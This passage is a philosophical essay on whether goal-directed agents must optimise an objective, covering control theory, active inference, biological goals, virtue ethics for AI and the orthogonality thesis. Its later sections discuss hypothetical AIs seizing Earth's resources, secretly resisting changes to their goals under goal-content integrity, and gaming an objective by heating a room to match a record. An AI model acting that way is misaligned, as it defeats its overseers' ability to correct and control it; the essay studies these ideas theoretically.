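The k1 term pulls the mass towards the target like a spring, and the k2 term slows it down like a brake. As long as both numbers, called *gains*, are positive, the mass always settles at the target. To see why, consider the quantity

E = ½·k1·x² + ½·v²

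E changes at the rate −k2·v², so it falls whenever the mass is moving. The mass can stay at rest only at the target, because anywhere else the spring term would start it moving again. E must therefore fall to zero.

Now ask whether the controller also minimises a cost. The standard kind of cost adds up squared errors and squared effort over the whole journey:

cost = ∫ (q1·x² + q2·v² + u²) dt

The weights q1 and q2 determine how much errors of position and velocity matter, and neither may be negative. The course notes *Optimal Control* show how to get from the weights to the best gains by solving what engineers call a Riccati equation. Solving it backwards for this mass gives the weights that would make a given pair of gains the best:

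q1 = k1² and q2 = k2² − 2·k1

We can check this without the Riccati equation. Multiply out the square of (u + k1·x + k2·v), and use the fact that *u* is the rate at which *v* changes and *v* the rate at which *x* changes. For every way of pushing the mass that brings it to rest at the target,

∫ (k1²·x² + (k2² − 2·k1)·v² + u²) dt = C + ∫ (u + k1·x + k2·v)² dt

where C depends only on the starting position and speed. The last integral can't be negative, and the controller makes it zero. The controller therefore achieves the lowest possible value of the left-hand side, which is C.

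If k2² is at least 2·k1, the left-hand side is a cost of the standard kind. If k2² is smaller, the weight on velocity is negative, and the controller is not optimal for any cost of the standard kind. The table gives three examples in which the mass starts at rest, one metre from the target.

| k1 | k2 | Overshoot | Weight on position | Weight on velocity | Minimises a standard cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
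| 1 | 1 | 16 cm | 1 | −1 | no |
| 1 | 1.41 | 4 cm | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | none | 1 | 2 | yes |

The controller with both gains at 1 overshoots the target, comes back and settles. It recovers from a push and works from any starting point, so it pursues its target as reliably as the others, but it doesn't minimise any standard cost. It still comes close to the optimum when the cost is squared position plus squared effort, with a total of 1.5 on this journey against a minimum of 1.41. Replacing the squares with fourth, sixth or higher even powers relaxes the condition on the gains, but never enough to include this controller.

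Kalman's condition applies to linear controllers in general. If an engineer cuts the feedback loop and sends a steady oscillation in at the cut, the difference between what goes in and what comes back is called the *return difference*. Kalman proved that a stable controller is optimal for some standard cost if and only if the return difference is at least as large as the oscillation sent in, at every frequency. Wherever it is smaller, feedback amplifies disturbances. With both gains at 1, the return difference drops to 0.87 times the size of the input for an oscillation that repeats about every four and a half seconds, so the controller makes such disturbances about 15 per cent larger.

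This maximising description has real content, since an engineer can measure a controller and find that no such description fits it. That is possible only because Kalman restricted the costs. Without the restriction, the square of (u + k1·x + k2·v) would qualify as a cost, and it is zero for any controller that follows its own law. But we need to know the law before we can write this cost down, and a controller that drove the mass away from the target would minimise its own version equally well, so the cost explains no more than the function that rewards a robot for whatever it does. A more interesting way to relax the restriction is to allow negative weights. The controller with both gains at 1 then minimises squared position minus squared velocity plus squared effort, a cost that rewards speed. The mathematics allows this, but a designer who only wanted the mass to reach the target would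 have had no reason to reward speed.

A controller can pass Kalman's test without computing anything. A spring and a shock absorber of the right strengths would push the mass exactly as the motor does. Together they would minimise the standard cost function without being an internal optimiser. The same spring with a weaker shock absorber would still bring the mass to the target, but would not minimise that cost function.

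### Counting arrival at a target as optimisation

Some writers would call all these controllers optimisers. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even if disturbed on the way. The mass qualifies with any positive gains, and so does a thermostat together with its heater and room.

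This definition is useful for identifying systems that reliably push the world in one direction, but it settles the present question through its choice of what to call optimisation. A system that reaches the same result from many starting points despite disturbances already has most of what we mean by goal-directed behaviour, so goal-directed behaviour will nearly always involve optimisation in Flint's sense. It doesn't follow that the system compares options, or that it performs as well as possible by any standard measure. In the example of the mass, E falls to zero under all three controllers, whether or not they reduce it in the best possible way.

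The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a similar account of goals in the 1970s. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) explains that Nagel required a system to be *plastic*, meaning that it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistent*, meaning that internal adjustments keep it on course. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90 per cent. But a marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, and returns there if nudged. To exclude the marble, Nagel added a condition that Okasha finds somewhat obscure. Flint can accept the marble as an optimising system, but anyone who equates optimisation in this sense with having a purpose must then say that the marble has a purpose.

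### Active inference

*Active inference*, a neuroscience theory associated above all with Karl Friston, does without reward but still involves optimisation. It treats an agent as something that predicts what it will observe and tries to avoid surprise. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares this view with the usual one of agents as utility maximisers. In both, the agent can't see the true state of the world directly. It uses a model of how states produce observations and how actions change states to predict the likely results of each policy.

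The *surprise* of an observation is a number that is larger the less probable the agent thought the observation was. Measured in bits, an observation with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3. When an observation arrives, a utility maximiser updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which is exact but may require an enormous calculation. An active predictor considers only beliefs of some simple kind and adopts the one with the lowest *variational free energy*:

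F = gap between the belief and the exact Bayesian belief + surprise of the observation

The gap between F and the surprise is never negative. The observation has already arrived, so the agent can no longer change how surprising it was, and lowering F can only bring its belief closer to the exact one. This also takes less computation, because the agent can compute F without summing over every possible state of the world. If the agent can adopt any belief, it ends up with the same one as the utility maximiser.

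Goals come in as expected observations. The agent has a *goal distribution*, which assigns high probabilities to the observations that it would like to receive. In Levine's example, a creature that gives nearly all the probability to a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising, and puts on a coat. The agent scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, and the lowest score wins:

score = expected surprise, measured against the goal distribution − information that the agent expects to gain

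Suppose an animal's goal distribution gives a warm night probability 0.9 and a cold night 0.1. A warm night has a surprise of 0.15 bits and a cold night 3.32 bits. The animal can sleep under a bank, which is warm on a random 80 per cent of nights, or in an unfamiliar burrow, which is either always warm (probability 0.7) or always cold. The bank has an expected surprise of 0.79 bits, and the animal would learn nothing about the burrow by sleeping there, so the bank's score is 0.79. The burrow has an expected surprise of 1.10 bits, but a night there would reveal which kind of burrow it is. Subtracting those 0.88 bits of information gives a score of 0.22, which is lower than the bank's, so the animal tries the burrow.

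Levine shows that minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility if we take the logarithm of an observation's probability in the goal distribution as its utility. We can also convert any bounded utility function over observations into a goal distribution. The goal distribution is therefore still an objective, written in another notation. This objective has the same limits as a Markov reward, because each observation adds a separate amount to the total. For example, it couldn't express the task of pressing different buttons in two rooms unless the observations included a record of the last button pressed. A goal distribution over whole futures would remove this limit.

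The information term changes behaviour. A utility maximiser values information only for what it can do with it later. If many nights lie ahead, it too may try the burrow, because a warm burrow could be used again. On the last night of its life it would choose the bank, while the active predictor would still choose the burrow. Levine regards valuing information for its own sake as a substitute for planning far ahead that needs less computation. Together with the goal distribution, it is also the standard answer to the objection that an agent that wanted only to avoid surprise would stay in a dark, quiet room for ever.

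An active predictor that actually computes these scores is an internal optimiser, because it picks the policy with the lowest score. If the scores only fit an animal's behaviour, they are a maximising description of it. The theory gives no example of a purpose without an objective in either case.

### What adapting to new mechanisms requires

Both of Levine's views give the agent a model of the world. A thermostat has none, and it can't adapt if someone converts its heater into a cooler. Levine presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that can cope with such changes. It covers single decisions that an agent makes under many different alterations to its surroundings, when the agent is told about each alteration beforehand. If the agent does nearly as well as possible under all of them, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything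 relevant to its success.

The method is to find the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, the first of which works only on patients with a certain gene and the second only on patients without it. An experimenter varies the share of patients with the gene and records when the doctor switches. If she switches at 60 per cent, where she expects both drugs to do equally well, she must think the second drug's cure rate among the patients it suits is 1.5 times the first's (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 × 1). Many such experiments together reveal the whole model.

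The theorem doesn't show how the agent stores this information, or whether it stores it as a model at all. It assumes near-optimal choices, so it can't prove that agents must optimise. For feedback accounts, it means that correcting errors is enough only while pushing in a given direction keeps having the same effect. An agent that copes with a wide range of changes has to be sensitive to how its surroundings work, though it may not need to compare plans by a score.

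### Organisms as self-maintaining systems

Many biologists and philosophers think that accounts based on feedback and on free energy both leave out what is special about living things. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that free-energy descriptions may fit pendulums, power grids and candles as well as organisms. They have a similar complaint about accounts based on stability. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all keep themselves in a steady or recurring state, but what counts as success for them has different origins. A person sets the thermostat's target temperature, whereas a cell has to maintain certain conditions to continue existing.

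In accounts of this kind, a system has purposes of its own if its parts and processes keep rebuilding one another. An enzyme in a cell has a function because it speeds up reactions that help sustain the cell, which in turn makes the enzyme. A candle flame meets this condition only in part, because its heat melts the wax that feeds it but doesn't make the wick. López-Díaz and Gershenson define goal-directedness as maintenance that favours the system's survival, and they reserve "agency" for systems that also anticipate possible futures and adjust their interactions with their surroundings accordingly. An animal that stores food before winter would be a clear case. They propose ways to measure such differences, but describe the proposals as provisional.

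This account mainly concerns whose goal it is, and an owner's goal might be just as easy to state as a cell's. But it does suggest that the most basic biological goals resemble aspirations with upper and lower bounds more than quantities to maximise. To stay alive, an organism must keep its temperature, salt and water within limits, and it may gain nothing from having more of any of them. A cell can meet such goals by correcting errors. Some philosophers find a similar structure in human practices such as mathematics, which sustain themselves by being done well.

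Almost everything known about self-maintenance comes from organisms that natural selection has shaped. These organisms are therefore products of optimisation, even if they compare no options. Whether self-maintaining chemistry came before natural selection is a question about the origin of life, which López-Díaz and Gershenson don't try to answer. They order systems by which organisational relations each retains, but stress that this order is not an evolutionary ladder.

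### Whether organisms literally have goals

Okasha asks whether statements about goals in biology are literally true. He doubts that all the processes people call goal-directed have much in common. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds the stream where it hatched, but explaining one doesn't help explain the others. These cases may have in common only that they remind us of someone trying to do something, and people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none.

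Okasha also thinks that definitions based on behaviour alone have failed. They count the marble as goal-directed, and they can't single out one goal from the many that fit the same behaviour. They also can't easily explain how a salmon can be heading for a stream that has dried up, since the stream can no longer send back signals. The biologist Ernst Mayr located the goal in an evolved genetic program, but Okasha considers this at best a metaphor, because the activity of genes depends so much on their surroundings. He finds it more promising to say that a goal-directed system has an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. A salmon could then represent the stream, and head for it, even after the stream had dried up.

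On this view, whether a system has goals would depend on its internal mechanism, but not every goal-directed system would be an internal optimiser. As Okasha describes it, a goal-directed system might compare the represented goal with its actual state and then change that state. It can do this with one target and one error, without considering any alternative.

Okasha thinks it likely that some animals literally have goals, because human actions result from mental representations and other animals have brains related to ours. But some behaviour that looks planned follows a simple rule. *Portia* spiders take long detours to reach their prey, even when they lose sight of it. Experiments indicate that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view, although they seem to plan the route in advance. The spider's behaviour is still goal-directed in the broad sense, because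 it reaches its prey around obstacles.

Evolutionary biologists also speak of organisms as trying to maximise their fitness. Okasha considers this a useful metaphor. A honeybee that eats another worker's eggs has no desire to help the queen's offspring survive, although the behaviour evolved because it helps them. An animal's goal may also differ from the benefit that led its behaviour to evolve. Experiments with artificial lights can show that some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them constant, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators.

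The metaphor works only if an organism's traits all serve the same end, which Okasha calls *unity of purpose*. Usually they do, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress conflict among their genes. In one species of fruit fly, however, some males carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy sperm with a Y chromosome. This helps those genes spread but leaves the fly with far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and so let the parasite complete its life cycle. Natural selection shaped this behaviour by favouring the fluke, and most of the ant's other behaviour by favouring the ant, so the ant's behaviour as a whole did not evolve to increase any single measure of success.

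## The philosophical case for acting from practices instead of goals

Some philosophers think that practices such as mathematics and friendship sustain themselves much as a cell does, and that people who take part in them aren't trying to increase some outcome that can be described apart from the activity. Their arguments concern how people reason when they choose, so they bear mainly on whether a purposeful agent must internally optimise an objective. They hardly affect whether an agent's behaviour can be described as maximising something, since any behaviour fits some function.

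### Activities that are their own end

Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by distinguishing activities that aim at a product, as shipbuilding aims at a ship, from activities that are themselves the end. In the *Metaphysics* he gives seeing as an example of the second kind, because someone who is seeing has already seen, while someone who is building a house has not yet built it. He thought living well was also an activity of this kind.

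Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), imagines a child who gets sweets for playing chess and more sweets for winning. As long as the child plays only for the sweets, it has every reason to cheat if it won't be caught. Later it may come to care about things that only chess and similar games offer, such as a certain kind of strategic imagination, and it can't get those by cheating. MacIntyre calls these goods *internal* to the practice and the sweets *external* to it.

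In the 1990s, Elizabeth Anderson and T. M. Scanlon made a related point about what it is to value something. Scanlon observed that a man who betrayed one friend to make several new ones would not be showing how much he valued friendship. Anderson argued that people value things in many ways, including love, respect and admiration, and that rational action expresses these attitudes.

Philosophers describe the difference as one between *promoting* a value, or bringing about as much of it as possible, and *honouring* it, or letting it govern one's own conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Abe should break his promise if he wants as few broken promises as possible, but if he honours promises he will keep it, and most people would agree with him.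 *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) recounts Robert Nozick's version of the point, which concerns rights. Someone who only wanted to minimise violations of rights would kill one innocent person to stop somebody else from killing two.

Abe still has a goal in the broad sense, since he may plan carefully to keep his promise and change the plan if his train is late. But he isn't trying to reduce the number of broken promises in the world.

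### What a mathematician tries to do

Grietzer (2026) argues in *After Orthogonality* that rational people don't have goals, and that AI systems shouldn't either. On Grietzer's account, people act rationally by fitting their actions to practices, which are networks of actions, dispositions, standards and resources that develop and sustain themselves.

Grietzer's argument is narrower than the slogan of acting from practices instead of goals. A mathematician who hopes to prove a lemma before lunch plainly has a goal, but Grietzer denies that she ideally reasons by valuing outcomes separately from the actions that lead to them and then choosing her actions on that basis.

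Suppose a good life includes mathematics, friendship and gymnastics. The puzzle is what makes the actions in these activities good. If they are good only because someone chose them rationally, they become a kind of ritual, yet gymnasts practise flips to get better at flips. If they are good only as means, it is hard to say what they are means to. Friends talk openly to deepen their friendship, but it is unclear what would be good about friendship if talking openly weren't part of it. Grietzer concludes that people in such activities aim to take part well in something open-ended.

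The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao's writing on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many merits, such as elegant proofs, strong theorems and clear exposition. He adds that the best work is also part of a larger story, building on earlier achievements and leading to later ones, and that mathematicians can sense when a piece of work is "on to something". Grietzer summarises this pattern as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and a kind person promotes kindness by acting kindly.

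Grietzer thinks that splitting Tao's account into a list of merits to maximise and a theory about which work produces most of them gets Tao's reasoning backwards. Good work of one kind tends to produce good work of other kinds, and Tao takes this as a sign that there may be a single notion of quality behind them all. If freedom reliably makes people healthier and more comfortable, someone who reasons from outcomes may decide that it matters only as a means to health and comfort, whereas Grietzer takes the same link as evidence that freedom is worth caring about for its own sake. People often argue as Grietzer does. Defenders of quantum physics, for example, mention the technology it has made possible without meaning that this is its only value.

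This is a convincing description of how people defend what they value, but it is weak evidence about how they choose. Tao also recommends looking for the larger story because it may bring "the greatest long-term benefit" to mathematics, and someone trying to maximise that benefit could have written the same thing. Grietzer accepts that Tao's account could describe either a way of working or a quantity to increase, and explains the ambiguity by saying that both ordinarily lead to the same choices.

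### When excellence produces more excellence

Doing an activity well and promoting its future excellence lead to the same choices only if the activity has a certain causal structure, which Grietzer calls the *material efficacy condition*. Of the mathematical actions open to someone, the best by the standards of mathematics must also be roughly the best for producing excellent mathematics in future. Health has a similar structure. A healthy tiger is likely to still be healthy in five minutes, because its body repairs itself and it can hunt. Grietzer thinks we would have no concept of health without this tendency to persist, though it doesn't define a healthy tiger, since it is equally true of a healthy person.

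Acting is another example. A talented beginner can join a regional theatre, act well, attract better directors and improve by working with them. Or she can first become President of the United States, and then famous directors will be eager to help her. For the practice to compete with general power-seeking, routes like the first must work roughly as well as routes like the second.

The match between good mathematics and useful mathematics is never perfect. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the division would be poor mathematics but also the most useful mathematics anyone could do.

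The condition also compares mathematical actions only with one another, so it leaves out options like bribing a minister, which might do more for the future of mathematics than any proof. Grietzer thinks practitioners are right to leave such options out, and cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists devoted to maximising truth would predictably turn to fraud. If scientists influence their field only by submitting research, the field can test each contribution and keep what proves fruitful. Grietzer compares this to natural selection. If the comparison is apt, the standards of a science are partly a product of optimisation, even if no scientist compares options by a score.

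### A decision rule and its limits

Grietzer also proposes a decision rule for virtues such as kindness and honesty, which apply to every activity. An act's *x-ness* is a rating of how kind or honest it is. The agent adds an amount based on the act's x-ness to an amount based on the total x-ness it expects of its own later acts. Both amounts have an upper limit, which is tighter for the later acts.

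We can make this concrete by letting present x-ness run from 0 to 10 and setting

score = present x-ness + (future x-ness ÷ 10, but never more than 3)

Suppose a journalist who values honesty has three options. She can publish all her findings today. She can hold back one minor finding for a week, which will keep a source who can help with later stories. Or she can print a false story that will get her promoted to editor, with decades of honest journalism to follow.

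| Option | Present honesty | Future honesty | Score | Score without the limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 9 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Hold back one finding | 8.5 | 40 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Print a false story | 3 | 1,000 | 6 | 103 |

She holds back the finding, which lowers her present honesty by half a point, but refuses to print the false story. Future honesty can add at most three points, so she will never give up more than three points of present honesty, however much future honesty she would gain. Without that limit, she would print the false story.

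The limit protects her honesty only if she has a fairly honest option. If her best honest option were rated 2 for the present and 5 for the future, it would score 2.5, and a completely dishonest act with a future rating of 1,000 would beat it with a score of 3. Grietzer assumes such situations are rare, because there is almost always an act that is both very kind and good at spreading kindness. This is the material efficacy condition again. Whether it holds for kindness and honesty in hard circumstances is a factual question that the essay doesn't investigate.

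The rule can also lead the journalist to interfere with her own later choices. Suppose that tomorrow she will choose between an act rated 9 with nothing to follow and an act rated 3 that leads to 15 points of later honesty. Tomorrow these will score 9 and 4.5, so she will choose the more honest act. Today, however, both acts lie in the future, so their totals of 9 and 18 add only 0.9 and 1.8 to the scores of today's options. She would therefore sacrifice a little honesty today to commit herself to the less honest act tomorrow. One could reply that arranging today to deceive people tomorrow is already dishonest and should get a low rating. That seems right, but it relies on the judgement behind the ratings, rather than the formula, to prevent the problem.

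An agent that calculates these scores and picks the highest is an internal optimiser. Grietzer's earlier essay, *Some Thoughts on Virtue Ethics for AIs*, points out that the formula only describes behaviour and that the agent need not represent it. An agent that doesn't represent the formula can still be described as maximising something, but the description is rather artificial. Grietzer concedes this in the notes to *After Orthogonality*, claiming only that the resulting utility function would look unnatural and would mix actions with outcomes.

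So the journalist has no final state to reach and no total to raise without limit, but she does have an objective as long as the ratings are fixed. The better argument for doing without an objective is that the standards of a practice are not fixed. Mathematicians revise their idea of good mathematics by trying to do it, and Grietzer holds that this process partly defines what good mathematics is. If so, no complete scoring function exists beforehand for a mathematician to maximise.

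Adding up excellence also makes little sense outside a practice. Someone who wanted to maximise philosophical excellence, and thought Aristotle's philosophy was the greatest, would have to ask whether to fill the universe with copies of ancient Greek philosophy, a question no philosopher needs to answer when deciding what to write next.

An opponent could say that mathematicians are gradually discovering a standard that has always existed, and Tao's conjecture about a single notion of quality fits this reading. It is hard to think of an observation that would decide between the two readings.

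### Rewriting practices as maximisation

Moral philosophers have long debated whether a view like this is really a form of maximisation. To *consequentialise* a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes such that acting for the best outcome gives the same verdicts as the theory. Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to take whatever the theory considers relevant about an act and build it into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Schroeder explains in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) that an absolute ban on lying can be represented by having each person assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. Abe's case requires a ranking that differs from person to person, since Abe ranks breaking one promise himself as worse than others breaking two, and Bert ranks the same outcomes differently.

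Any behaviour can be rewritten as maximisation by choosing a function that rewards whatever the agent does, such as one that rewards a twitching robot for every twitch. Moral theories can be rewritten in a similar way. Dreier argued in 2011 that two theories with the same verdicts are like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, two notations for one thing. If so, neither is more fundamental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the procedure also works in the other direction. Kantians hold that right acts show respect for humanity. If we stipulate that an act shows respect exactly when it maximises pleasure, we have turned utilitarianism into a Kantian theory. We could similarly turn a pure maximiser into a practitioner by stipulating that excellence consists in maximising. We therefore can't infer how an agent reasons from the fact that its behaviour can be rewritten, and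 Grietzer's claim is about how the agent reasons.

Brown also proves that some theories resist the recipe if "the good" means one fixed ranking of outcomes that everybody ought to maximise. A theory fits such a ranking if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It gives everyone the same aims.
- It always leaves at least one permissible act.
- If it permits A and forbids B in one situation, it never permits B in another situation where A is available.

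A satisficing theory can fail the last condition. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent as much well-being as the best available act. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120 units of well-being, the threshold is 96, and choosing 80 is wrong. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the threshold falls to 80, and choosing 80 becomes right, although 100 is still available. No fixed ranking of outcomes can produce both verdicts.

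Abe's morality fails the first condition because it gives Abe and Bert different aims. This matters for moral theory but not much here, since Abe and Bert might each still be maximising something of their own. Grietzer's rule doesn't avoid maximisation either. At any one moment it gives every act a score that doesn't depend on the other options, and some act always scores highest, so a single agent who follows it meets the other two conditions. A better example of acting by the standards of a practice without maximising would be a mathematician who was content with any problem nearly as good as the best she could see.

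Another defence of goals is that every intentional action has an end, even if the end is only to perform the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who runs merely with the aim of running. Aristotle could have agreed that an action can be its own end. But an end of this kind doesn't give the runner any quantity to increase.

### Whether a virtue can guide choice

People who discuss AI agents driven by virtues have raised a more practical objection. One critic argues that reasoning from consequences is a general method for turning intelligence into action, because an agent can predict each plan's consequences and choose the plan that does best by some criterion. To this critic, a virtue seems to be only the pattern of behaviour that some motive produces, so an agent can't use it to choose a plan. A programmer could build a loyal friend by listing what one would do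 in various situations, but every new situation would need a new entry.

Defenders reply that virtuous people predict consequences too, and that Aristotle counted practical wisdom among the virtues. *Aligning to Virtues* gives the example of someone who follows a rule against lying but still misleads people. An honest person tries to be understood correctly, and needs intelligence to foresee how others will take her words. The critic accepted that a virtue may involve prediction but wanted to see the rule that turns predictions into choices.

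Grietzer's formula is such a rule, though it meets the demand by picking the highest score. A satisficer could instead consider acts as they occur to her, predict how each would affect people, and perform the first that is honest enough. She would use her intelligence to judge acts without looking for the best one. This doesn't explain how she comes to think of good candidates, an ability that probably accounts for much of what we call practical wisdom.

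Sometimes a virtue is easier to specify than the matching objective. Suppose a machine must keep an honest record of a room's temperature. The policy "write down what the thermometer shows" is simple. But if the machine's objective is to minimise the difference between the temperature and the record, it can also succeed by writing down 20 and then heating the room to 20 degrees.

The debate matters for AI because many different goals make the same means useful, above all power. This tendency is known as *instrumental convergence*. *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue driven AIs* asks whether it applies to agents driven by virtues. Grietzer argues that an AI that maximised its own future transparency might secretly plot to stop people making it less transparent, whereas one that promoted transparency by transparent means would not.

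Critics answer that an agent with virtues still has to pursue ordinary goals, and that the danger returns if it pursues them very effectively. One critic, commenting on *Aligning to Virtues*, would want an AI in charge of aviation safety to care more about whether planes crash than about its own integrity. Another commenter replied that a system that cared only about preventing crashes would destroy all the planes. Both examples are exaggerated, and neither side offers experiments, but the examples suggest that a virtuous agent would need some goals about outcomes. It is hard, for instance, to love someone without wanting things to go well for them.

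### Where a practice ends

Grietzer's own main doubt is about what counts as part of a practice. A mathematician working on a proof picks up a pen, takes a bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines to stay awake. An AI mathematician opens a programming tool, searches for new papers and perhaps takes over the Earth's resources to get more computing power. It isn't obvious which of these actions are part of doing mathematics. Grietzer thinks that practices probably have natural boundaries that exclude the takeover, but calls the question complex.

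The decision rule can't settle whether the takeover counts as mathematics, because that has to be judged before the takeover can be scored. Suppose the takeover would yield 1,000 points of future mathematics. If it isn't mathematics itself, it rates 0 for the present and scores 3. If it counts as the opening step of an excellent proof, it may rate 9 and score 12, more than any of the journalist's options.

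Much necessary work, such as building offices for mathematicians, also lies outside the boundary of the practice it supports. Grietzer suggests that supporting a practice is itself a practice with its own standards, as couples therapy is distinct from the relationship it supports. But a therapist AI on Mars might look after one couple perfectly while stripping the Earth of resources to become a better therapist. Grietzer answers that virtues such as kindness, honesty and respect must govern how people and machines carry out every other practice. A kind mathematician would not seize the Earth's computers, however many theorems they would yield. But because kindness applies to everything, it has no boundary that could rule out options in advance, so the agent must weigh it against mathematics and sometimes against honesty. Grietzer leaves open whether the virtues share a core that could guide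 this weighing.

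## Whether a reflective agent would give up its objectives

Grietzer argues that people can act rationally without final goals, which are things an agent wants for their own sake. A separate question is whether an agent that starts with an objective would keep it after thinking it over. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only objective is to maximise the number of paperclips.

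People who expect a reflective agent to change often conflate three claims. The agent might revise its final goal and come to want thumbtacks, exchange its goal for a better one, such as preserving ecosystems, or end up with no final goal at all. Only the third claim would show that an intelligent agent can outgrow objectives altogether, because in the first two cases the agent may still be maximising something.

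The arguments mostly concern internal optimisers, because they assume an agent that scores its options, including the option of changing itself. The agents are hypothetical, so the arguments can show what follows from having an objective but not what real systems do.

### Intelligence without better goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing diseases. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

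The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes it from the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, since both serve survival and growth. This objection is a reason to doubt the stronger claim, at least for products of natural selection, but Bostrom could accept it. He too would expect an evolved alien to care about things like food and injury, but says a machine need not care about either. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only that making a system very capable doesn't guarantee it any particular final goal.

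### Judging a new goal by the old one

The thesis leaves open whether an agent will keep the goal it has. Bostrom has a separate argument for this, which he calls *goal-content integrity*. Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed yet, so it judges the change by its present objective, U, and will adopt a new objective, V, only if

expected U after adopting V > expected U after keeping U

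If an agent whose final goal is to make paperclips expects to make a million by keeping that goal and a thousand by switching to another, it will keep the goal. It will also try to stop anyone else from changing it. The argument applies only to final goals. The agent will drop a subgoal, such as mining iron, as soon as it finds a better source of metal.

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may still change its final goal on purpose:

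- Other agents can see its goals and use them to decide whether to trust it. It may then make keeping its word a final goal, so that they will deal with it.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- Its final goal is partly about its own goals. It may want to become the kind of agent that compassion motivates, for example.
- Part of its objective costs more to store than it is worth. Say a rule about paperclips in orbit takes up memory that could otherwise yield ten paperclips. If there is one chance in a thousand that the rule will ever matter, and it would then save 5,000 paperclips, it is worth only five, so the agent deletes it.

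In all these cases the agent's present goal favours the change. People seem less protective of their goals. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, knowing that they will come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who loves a child, or to experience being a parent.

Goal-content integrity also requires a goal that extends into the future. An agent that cares only about the paperclips it makes in the next minute loses nothing if its goal changes tomorrow. Designers may also be able to remove an agent's incentive to protect its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to convert goals that place no value on their own preservation into versions that accept updates.

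Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality*, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Goal-content integrity relies only on means-rationality. If an agent drops its paperclip goal at noon, it no longer has that goal afterwards, so it isn't failing to take the means to any end it has.

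This seems right about what means-rationality forbids, but it is less informative about what an internal optimiser will do. If such an agent scores its options, including deleting its goal, by how many paperclips they lead to, deletion will normally score too low to be chosen, whether or not the agent considers it irrational.

### Müller and Cannon on general intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for fearing a superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that such an AI would escape human control assumes *general* intelligence, like ours but greater, while the orthogonality thesis assumes *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They accept each claim in its own sense of intelligence, but deny that the two can be combined.

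Müller and Cannon use the example of a program that plays the board game Go. To become dangerous, it must think about more than the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why an agent that can realise such things would stop before it realised that some things matter more than winning at Go. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them and then act on the new ones, so one would expect a greater general intelligence to be able to do the same.

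They mention four ways to resist this conclusion, and *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) discusses each in turn.

- *The AI can't reflect on its goals.* He rejects this, because a superintelligence by definition surpasses people in virtually every kind of thinking that matters.
- *It can but doesn't.* He thinks it would reflect constantly on its subgoals and sometimes on its final goal, though how often is an open question that may depend on its design.
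- *It reflects but never revises.* He thinks this is nearly true, because the AI would judge any new goal by the old one.
- *It revises its goal but doesn't act on the new one.* He rejects this too, since an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve.

Häggström also denies that the Go program would be missing a truth. If "better" means "leads to more wins", it is false that keeping a promise is better when the number of wins is the same. A more intelligent agent would be less likely to believe this, just as it would be less likely to believe other falsehoods.

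The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had never been to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that". This answer protects the claim that agents keep their final goals, but makes it almost empty. Whatever an agent turns to, one can say that its real goal allowed for the change, much as one can find a utility function to fit any behaviour. Häggström admits to some circularity, because he assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

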